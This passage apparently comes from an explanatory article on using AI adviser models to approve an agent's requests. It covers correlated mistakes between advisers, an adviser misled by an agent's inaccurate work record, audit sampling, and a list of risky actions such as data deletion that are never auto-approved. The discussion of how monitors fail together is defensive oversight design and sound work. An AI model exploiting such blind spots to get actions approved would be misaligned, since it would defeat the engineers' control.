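Using advisers from different companies reduces shared mistakes, but not by much. In the same study, two models from one company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies, so the pairs a company would most like to use may also make the most similar mistakes. Choosing advisers by how they were produced may work better than choosing them by company, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that differences in how models were produced predict how often they fail together.

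Giving the advisers different information may help more. Anthropic's adviser has no tools and reads the agent's record of its work. If that record wrongly describes a folder as unused, the adviser starts from the same mistake, however capable it is. An adviser that checks the folder's access log can catch the error, even if it is the same model as the agent.

Besides auditing the models' answers in general, engineers should check a random sample of the requests on which the advisers agreed, which can show whether the advisers' errors overlap. Requests on which the advisers disagreed reach the engineers anyway. In the example, a check of 100 agreed answers would find at least one error 93% of the time if the advisers share half of their mistakes, but only 24% if their errors are independent. Checking 100 answers takes ten hours, so it suits an occasional test of each new pair of advisers better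 than a daily routine.

The company shouldn't rely on advisers for some requests. Anthropic lists actions that Claude Code never approves automatically in any mode, though users can switch off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands in the most permissive one. By contrast, the reviewer model for OpenAI's coding agent can approve a high-risk action if the user has given enough authorisation. The company's own list of such requests might include deleting customer data, spending money, and anything that depends on what the engineers want rather than on facts.

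If the list covers 30 of the 960 requests that the advisers would have answered, sending those to engineers adds 150 dollars to the 320. The company has to apply the list before the first adviser sees a request, because a rule at a higher tier can't catch requests the first adviser has already answered.
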